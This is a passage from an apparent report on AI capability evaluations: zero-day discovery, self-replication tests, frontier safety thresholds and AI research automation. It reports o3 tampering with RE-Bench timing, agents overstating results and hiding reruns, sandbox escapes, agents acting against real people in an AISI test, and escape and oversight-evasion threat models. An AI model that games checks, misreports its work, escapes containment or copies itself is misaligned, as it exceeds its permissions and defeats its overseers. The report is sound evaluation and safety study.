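More recently, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests the discovery, demonstration and repair of 920 flaws in 139 projects. It covers more of the job, but the flaws are still historical.

### Searching software in use

Big Sleep, an agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team, found its first real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google Project Zero (2024) reported it to SQLite's developers in early October 2024, and they fixed it the same day. The quick fix is strong confirmation that the flaw was real, because a program's developers are good judges of that.

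In July 2025 Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had helped find another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were about to use. Google Cloud credited both the agent and the company's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers, so it is hard to tell how much Big Sleep would have found without the human investigators.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, removed that uncertainty. The rules barred human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security firm that took second place. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. Planting flaws gives a test a known total, but the published rates still differ. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the share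 found at 77% of 70 planted flaws. Elsewhere DARPA puts it at 86%, which matches 54 out of the 63 challenges counted in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The organisers reported these to the people maintaining the code, who had already found and repaired one themselves. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA then paid finalists to continue working on important software, and that they had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

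DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, but a success could be a demonstration, a repair or an assessment, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, that they found.

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview less structure. They put a program and its code in an isolated container, asked the model in one paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it read the code and run experiments. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files that Claude had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviewed each report and filtered out trivial ones. People chose the programs and built this procedure, but almost all the discoveries needed no human help after the opening prompt. Testing such abilities has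 made it harder to keep test environments isolated, as illustrated by the sandbox escapes that Kovacs (2026) describes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

The oldest flaw they described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the realistic price is the just under $20,000 spent on the whole search of about a thousand runs. That search also produced several dozen other findings.

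Anthropic announced thousands of zero-days. Professional contractors had manually reviewed 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if this held for the rest, they had more than a thousand critical flaws. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings to the contractors first, so the 198 reports may not be typical. The larger total is therefore much less certain than the existence of the flaws developers have already fixed.

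### Cryptography and PHP

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two mathematical attacks found by Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected systems in use. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), the HAWK attack took about 60 hours to develop and verify and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees. People mainly managed the project and checked computations. Leiden University, which had helped design HAWK, acknowledged the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

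The amount of human guidance is open to interpretation. Willison (2026) highlighted the prompts that Anthropic published, in which a researcher complained that the models tended to assume the problem was impossible and didn't try. The researcher kept rejecting easier targets and asking for something worth publishing. This guidance required a sense of what would count as a worthwhile result, though not deep knowledge of cryptography. With weaker elicitation, the model could have looked incapable.

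The attack on HAWK is a real advance, but it is hard to tell how much skill it required. HAWK was a candidate in a US standards review, where experts expect to find weaknesses, and other researchers had broken an earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop.

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. The security firm Calif had found the first in August with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, during an OpenAI-funded audit. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, adds that OpenAI and another security organisation verified them.

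Human expertise mattered more here than in the Mythos Preview searches. Calif said in Constantin's article that it had used generally available models without special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Calif's *php2shell* explains that a Calif researcher had found a related PHP flaw in 2004, and that questions based on his earlier work led to the discovery within days.

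The case also weakens the claim that a model cannot answer from memory, because a model could have read earlier reports of the underlying bug. Someone reported it publicly in 2020, and auditors rediscovered it in 2024, but nobody had proved that an attacker could use it. Working with Calif's researchers, the model helped show that the apparently harmless bug was dangerous.

| Case | Who confirmed it | Human guidance | Cost |
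|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, SQLite (2024) | SQLite's developers | – | – |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | Organisers, for the planted flaws | None allowed | $359,000 for all teams |
| Mythos Preview, OpenBSD | OpenBSD's developers, who repaired it | One opening prompt | Under $20,000 for the search |
| Mythos Preview, HAWK | Anthropic's researchers; Leiden University acknowledged it | Project management and repeated prompting | About $100,000 |
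| PHP | Wiz, OpenAI and another organisation | Questions from PHP specialists | – |

### The missing denominator

Testers can't calculate what share of a real program's undiscovered flaws a model finds, because nobody knows how many there are. A model that finds 20 may have found nearly all of them or only a tiny fraction.

Testers can try to estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* flaws, with *c* in common, the total is roughly *ab*/*c*. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 open-source projects for new flaws. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both found. The estimated total is therefore 7 × 22 / 4, or about 39 flaws, and GPT-5 would have found just over half of them. The true total is probably much higher,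 because the two models are likely to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Testers can still compare models by having them search the same code. Anthropic gives each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and grades the worst crash it causes on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program, on ten targets. This ranks the models fairly, but it doesn't measure what share of the flaws either one found.

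Headline counts are harder to compare. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, and that Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities. Only the first figure counts flaws already found. Even if both did, some of the difference may come from Anthropic searching different software or spending different amounts on the searches.

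When the total number of flaws in a program is unknown, a discovery test is most useful if the model succeeds. One confirmed zero-day proves that the model, with that scaffold and that much human help, can find such a flaw. A fruitless search proves little, because the program may have had nothing to find or the tester may have looked in the wrong place. Calif had not expected to find anything critical in PHP, because it believed every major lab had already audited the language extensively with AI. Discovery tests can therefore show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but they are poor at ruling it out. Knowledge tests such as WMDP, by contrast, are most informative when the model scores low.

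### Counting and checking the results

The number of crashes agents cause can far exceed the number of new flaws they find. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents trying to reproduce known flaws caused 759 crashes in software versions that already contained the repair. Only 35 of those inputs still crashed the latest versions, and they exposed nine distinct new flaws, so the crash count was about eighty times the number of current flaws.

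False reports are a smaller problem where a program can check the answer. When Anthropic reported to Mozilla 112 memory errors that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, all of them proved real. Some flaws, such as a mistake in the rules about who may see a file, have no similar check, so people have to judge more of those reports themselves.

That work often falls on volunteers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes overstretched maintainers sorting real flaws from plausible false ones. The OpenAI programme it covers, which later funded the PHP audit, found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in its first week. OpenAI has security engineers review findings before they reach maintainers, and Anthropic pays contractors to do the same. The cost of a discovery test should include this expert time, which a figure for model usage leaves out. Duplicate discoveries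 add more work, since each team may report the same flaw separately.

Severity ratings can also be disputed. Google called the SQLite flaw from July 2025 critical, but The Hacker News (2025) reported a score of 7.2, well below the 9.0 that CVE-Bench required. The PHP bug seemed minor in 2020 and was still not fixed after the 2024 audit, yet the flaws that Calif built on it scored 9.2. A rating partly reflects what someone has managed to do with a flaw so far, so better attackers can make an old bug more severe without any change to the code.

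Outsiders often can't check the evidence, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. More than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired when Anthropic announced them. For some of these, the company published a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and it doesn't reveal the document's contents. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had written the document by the time of the announcement. Until then, readers have to trust the company that the flaw is real and as serious as it claims.

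## From self-replication to AI research as the main autonomy concern

The autonomy tests of 2023 addressed the worry that a model might cause harm without an attacker, whereas tests of hacking and flaw-finding mostly concern what an attacker could do with a model. Early that year, ARC tested GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to gain resources autonomously and evade human oversight. A model with that ability could obtain money, rent computers, copy itself onto them and keep running after its developer wanted it stopped. The models couldn't do this, but they had some success with parts of it, such as simple web tasks and getting people to do things for them.

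### The replication tasks of 2023

ARC Evals, now METR, used the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems it meets in the outside world. METR proposed this threat model in July 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Kinniment and colleagues published their paper that December, warning that once a system is capable of ARA, it may become much harder to set limits on what else it can do. A developer can't control which tools or further training a copy obtains on someone else's hardware.

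None of the twelve tasks required complete replication. One was to write a new agent that used OpenAI's models over the internet, and another was to write a script that restarted the agent whenever its machine rebooted. An agent that completed both tasks would have created a system much easier to stop than a true copy, because the model would still be on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI could close the account.

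Kinniment and colleagues' four agents completed only the easiest tasks but made some progress on the harder ones. Another researcher reproduced results from the study with a separately written agent (*Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*), so the findings did not depend entirely on one team's code.

OpenAI gave GPT-4o similar tasks in 2024. In one, it had to use a cloud computing account to get an openly available language model running. Others were simplified versions that offered hints or covered only one part of the job. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, the model completed some of the intermediate steps but succeeded in none of 100 trials.

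### From separate skills to complete copies

AISI has continued to test the component skills. It released a benchmark for them, RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025. That December, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorted its autonomy tasks into three groups: general skills that precede dangerous ones, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication. Models had become more successful at obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. Hyperight reports that two models reached a 60% success rate in the self-replication tests.

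That figure doesn't mean a model had a 60% chance of replicating, because, as in a network attack, the chance of failure grows with each step. At 60% per step, with no second attempts, a model would finish five steps only 8% of the time. An average can also hide a skill that the model never manages, and one missing skill may be enough to stop it. Testing the skills separately shows where a model fails, which helps in deciding what to guard. To find out whether it can combine them, testers have to let it try the whole sequence in a controlled environment.

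By 2026 several groups had done so, using a stricter definition of a copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the agent to reproduce its model weights, application code and software environment on other machines without human supervision. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), open-weight models broke into simple targets and replicated there, and the leading models succeeded considerably more often on the same targets.

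Anthropic reported similar results in October 2026. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) says that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, completed the whole replication process in Anthropic's simplified tests, as did stronger models. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish it. The results are good evidence that the stronger models can do the copying, but weaker evidence that they could spread through well-protected systems, because Anthropic had removed some security steps.

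### How the thresholds changed

Developers gave replication less weight in their policies even as models got better at it. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, treated ARA as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced that trigger with a "checkpoint" for autonomous capabilities, which would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that ARA, at the level it first considered, did not call for the stricter safeguards.

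The same update added a threshold for models that could "significantly advance AI development". In March 2025 Anthropic split this into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. By February 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the first level, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

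The July 2026 version gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

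Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run "additional copies of itself on hardware it rents", and separate levels for AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) has no replication level and defines its first AI research level as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) omits the example figure. It also changes the wording from a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress to one that "has been used" to do so, which means a model would meet this threshold only after the acceleration had happened.

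OpenAI formerly had a single category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025 it made AI self-improvement a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards, and moved ARA to a list of research categories, which it promised only to study further. A model reaches "High" self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach "Critical" is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

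| Date | Policy | Replication | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Trigger for stricter safeguards | – |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Critical capability level | Algorithmic progress at, for example, 3 times the pace; full automation |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Part of a checkpoint for more testing | Threshold added |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | No level | AI progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate; full automation |
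| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Research category | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time, or a superhuman research agent |
| April 2026 | Google 3.1 | No level | Substantial acceleration, with no figure; full automation of any capabilities team |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | No separate threshold | Twice the earlier rate of progress, or replacement of all research staff |

Other thresholds still cover part of the worry behind ARA. Google has a level for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control, and its security measures are meant partly to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could sabotage important work. It considers this most relevant to systems used inside AI companies, which could influence how their successors are trained. The 2023 tests were about models that had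 escaped, but these thresholds also cover models that do damage where they are already in use.

### Why developers turned to AI research

Anthropic makes the main argument for the change in its policy: automated research could accelerate AI progress until every other threat develops very quickly. A model that copies itself gains no new abilities unless it finds a way to improve them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that faster research could also improve defences, so the net effect is uncertain. But they suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because progress in safety is harder to measure.

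Companies are also trying to automate AI research, whereas no developer sells a model for its ability to escape. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday by mid-August. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Using models in its own research gives a developer evidence that a staged test can't provide. For other dangers, testers have to allow for attackers who get more out of the model than they did. Google doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its policy lets it use its own progress as evidence.

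The argument that research tests can stand in for replication tests is less convincing. The skills overlap, since getting a language model running on a cloud machine is ordinary engineering for an AI researcher. But research tasks usually don't require a model to raise money, pass identity checks or avoid being shut down. OpenAI gave the difference between the tests as a reason for separating the categories. It also thought the threat models for replication were not yet mature enough for tracking, which is a reason to keep studying the danger rather than dismiss it.

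### The case for still testing replication

Open-weight models are the strongest reason to keep these tests, because a developer can't cut off access to a model people have downloaded as it can with one on its own servers. Air and colleagues argue that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to cheap, widely available hardware, where containing it would be much harder. KSL's version of the October story reports Anthropic's estimate that small models might be months away from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

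The size of the most capable models still makes it somewhat harder for them to spread. A runaway copy would need the model's weights and much more computing power than a smaller model, perhaps on specialised equipment. A smaller model can run in more places but is less likely to replicate successfully. Testers therefore need to try models of several sizes, because the most capable model isn't necessarily the one most likely to spread.

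A self-replicating model also doesn't need its own motive, because someone could release it deliberately, as people have released computer worms. Air and colleagues think that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to do this. OpenAI's definition of ARA includes replication on a person's instructions, but only if the model doesn't also use abilities covered by another tracked category. A worm that hacks its way from machine to machine would presumably fall under cybersecurity instead. A model could therefore replicate dangerously without meeting OpenAI's definition of ARA, although the cybersecurity safeguards might still apply.

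There is less evidence that a model would start replicating on its own initiative. In *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (early 2026), the law firm CMS wrote that, according to AISI, there was not yet evidence of spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues say leading models have attempted to copy themselves in controlled evaluations, but that current systems may lack a lasting motivation to do so.

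However, agents have already acted outside their instructions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models in July 2026, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents were not trying to replicate, so the incident is little evidence of how often models would try. But it weakens any argument that the ability to replicate is harmless as long as nobody asks a model to do it.

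*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a more direct test of this. An agent has to balance the workload across copies of a model while an automated process periodically shuts some of them down to free up resources. The agent can protect its service by copying itself elsewhere. The test measures both what the agent can do and what it tends to do, and a tester would need to report these separately.

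### One success or a change of speed

In a replication test, as in a search for zero-days, one success proves more than many failures. If a model had a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts would all fail 37% of the time. Even if GPT-4o's 100 trials had all been attempts at the same task, its zero successes would have been compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. An attacker can try thousands of times, so a low success rate is only somewhat reassuring. But a single success doesn't show that copies would spread. They would spread only if each copy produced, on average, more than one working successor before someone shut it down.

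A research threshold concerns the speed of progress, so testers need a baseline to compare with the current measurement. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is 3³, or three years of normal algorithmic progress in one.

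The effect on researchers' productivity would have to be larger still. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour (*L*) and computing power for experiments (*C*) contribute equally to algorithmic progress, so that its pace is proportional to √(*L* × *C*). To triple the pace with the same computing power, a company needs the equivalent of nine times as much labour. If AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithmic progress would speed up by a factor of √2, and overall progress in Anthropic's example by only about 21%. It therefore mattered that Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold meant doubling progress, not productivity.

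The cause of a speed-up is also hard to establish. A company might progress faster because it hired more people or bought more chips. AI might also contribute heavily while other sources of progress shrink, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this second case would not meet its threshold, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". By November, accounts differed on whether the company had met it. Zinner reported that Anthropic had declared the threshold met, whereas Cotra quotes Anthropic as writing in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the company had already crossed it.

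OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is open to similar objections. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises it for requiring a fivefold speed-up where Anthropic requires a twofold one, and for not defining "generational improvement". The paper also says that self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's system card with no external evaluators. It proposes halting development once METR's time horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. That would be much easier to check, but it would measure the length of task a model can complete instead of the speed of research, and longer tasks might not mean faster progress at a company.

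Outsiders can run a replication test on any model they can access, but most of the evidence about a company's research speed is inside the company. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to track how researchers spend their time, how computing power is divided up and how much of the research budget goes on AI rather than staff. They recommend using these figures with benchmarks, which mostly cover software engineering and provide little evidence of how well a model chooses which ideas to pursue.

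## Testing whether AI can do AI research

The thresholds for AI research concern the pace of research across a whole company, but the early tests gave models one engineering task at a time. Research also involves choosing what to study and noticing when an approach has failed. A model can be good at engineering but poor at choosing problems, and measuring either skill doesn't directly show whether research as a whole has sped up.

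### Engineering problems with a score

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, consists of seven research-engineering problems, called environments. In these, participants have to:

- speed up a training script
- write a fast program for a graphics processor (GPU)
- repair a language model with scrambled word representations
- predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones
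- build a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations
- train GPT-2 to answer questions
- write a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems

Each environment comes with a weak starting solution and a scoring program. There is also a strong reference solution for comparison.

In the training-script environment, the participant receives a script that fine-tunes a language model correctly but slowly, and has to make it faster without changing its result. The participant might start by measuring how long each step takes, then cut out unnecessary file conversions or divide the work better among the GPUs. The scoring program times the new script and checks that it produces nearly the same model as the original, so that participants can't get a fast time by skipping the training.

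Raw scores from the seven environments are in different units, so METR rescales them:

normalised score = (*y* − *y*₀) / (*y*ᵣ − *y*₀),

where *y* is the participant's raw score, *y*₀ is the starting solution's and *y*ᵣ is the reference solution's. The starting solution therefore scores 0 and the reference scores 1. For the training script, the raw score is the logarithm of the running time, so each halving of the time earns the same credit. Suppose the original script took 400 seconds and the reference took 100. A participant who cut the time to 200 seconds would score 0.5, and one who cut it to 50 would score 1.5.

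To set the baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. METR compared them with agents running models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. It added up the time spent on separate attempts and took the best result, so the experts' 32-hour score was the best of four attempts.

The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per environment. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which is a large advantage while the person is still reading the code. One agent also wrote a faster GPU program than any expert did.

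Those results are now out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and are improving on tasks that are harder to score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other cases of agents beating experts, such as in optimising GPT-2-class language models.

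High scores on such tasks need to be checked for cheating. METR found in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs, for instance by tampering with the timing of its own program. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can choose a research problem, because METR had already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) covers other parts of the engineering by testing agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. A program scores each entry and compares it with the human leaderboard. At first, the best agent, which used o1-preview, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. By January 2026, an agent called ML-Master 2.0 had reached 56.4%. However, human entrants often had weeks to compete, while ML-Master 2.0 had 24 hours. Winners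 also tend to publish their methods, so a model may have read them.

In PaperBench (2025), agents have to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a language model marks their work against 8,316 criteria. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best initial score, 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. Replication covers more of a researcher's job than a single optimisation problem does, but the agent is still given the question and a method that works.

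### Agents with an open question

One way to test an agent's research choices is to have it produce a whole paper and submit it for anonymous peer review. The agent AI Scientist-v2 did this with three papers at a 2025 conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider such results weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers cheaply and report only the acceptances.

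Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, and asked each paper's authors to review the result as a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that analyses tables no longer resembles the data it is suited to.

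Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had GPUs for experiments, access to the open web, $3,000 of model credits and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, while people dealt only with logistics such as credentials and a bug in the scaffold. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

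Both papers were still clear rejections. On a scale of 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper 2 and the other paper 1. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after small tests that could not have shown whether they were right. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection led them to a weaker one. They finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

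The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later criticised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they needed to rethink the study. An AI reviewer that could reliably recognise good research could help train better researchers, but these runs can't show whether AI reviewers can do this. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

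Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But bias is unlikely to explain scores this low, since the agents' own reviewer also rejected the work. The scaffold doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because nearly all the same failures appeared when the researchers repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. The test is also harsh because it compares six days of an agent's work with papers that took people months.

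### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also leaves the choice of approach to the agent but scores the result numerically. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first use, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training. The evaluation compared their techniques with SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

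On a generous reading, Sol's technique produced 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, its share of SDPO's gain fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. The full report (Owen, 2026) puts Fable 5's technique at 2%, which the summary counts as no improvement.

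Fable 5 and Sol both overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance make a useless method look better. If chance varies each run's score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as an attempt "to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with better scores. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents readily gave up attractive claims. The difference may come from the models, but it may also come from Epoch AI's task, which gave them a score to raise.

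The agents had difficulty making an idea work as well as choosing one. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to have the SDPO paper in their training data and still did not fully match it. Astra did best, by building on a partial version of SDPO without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. These results qualify the finding that agents can do the engineering, because getting code to run is easier than making a new method work.

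The comparison method is a demanding standard because it had already succeeded. Many human ideas for new training methods presumably fail, and nobody gave a group of researchers the same task and 3,000 GPU-hours. The 15% therefore measures performance against one successful paper. A typical researcher might also have fallen well short of that paper's result.

### From single tasks to a company's pace

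Weak performance on open questions might matter little to a company if its staff choose the questions and agents do the rest. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. Most still predicted that a model able to solve the existing engineering tests would significantly accelerate research. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, argues that AI has already automated a major component of the work and is speeding up the people working alongside it.

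The easiest ways for a company to measure that effect are unreliable. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and a framing that might have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. But it objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

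Code output is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff were producing about eight times as much code by mid-2026. Kwa, a METR researcher, used an economic model to estimate the effect on productivity, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In a simple model of this kind, research output is proportional to √(code × other work). If the other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and computing power contribute equally, algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7. In Anthropic's example, algorithms and computing power each contribute a threefold gain. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress in that example speeds up by only about a third. The effect would be smaller still if some of the extra code were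 worthless.

Companies now combine several measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks agent use, the number of experiments and code changes, and a general index of its models' capabilities. Epoch AI has proposed tracking more than sixty research tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. The ratings could show which parts of the job still depend on people, but they would be judgements.

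### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside attempt to measure a company's research pace. It took eleven weeks and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, reviewed data on training, computing power, staffing and AI use, and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models.

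METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI. The main published evidence on the first question was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks on a single scale, so it can still track progress as individual benchmarks become too easy. METR compared the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its earlier rate.

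| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgement covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, according to METR, benchmark progress over the past year equalled that of the previous two years.

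METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, AI would be adding about 0.7 of the old rate and other causes about 0.2. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but it thought other non-AI factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI as the cause, which leaves that explanation less well supported than the acceleration itself.

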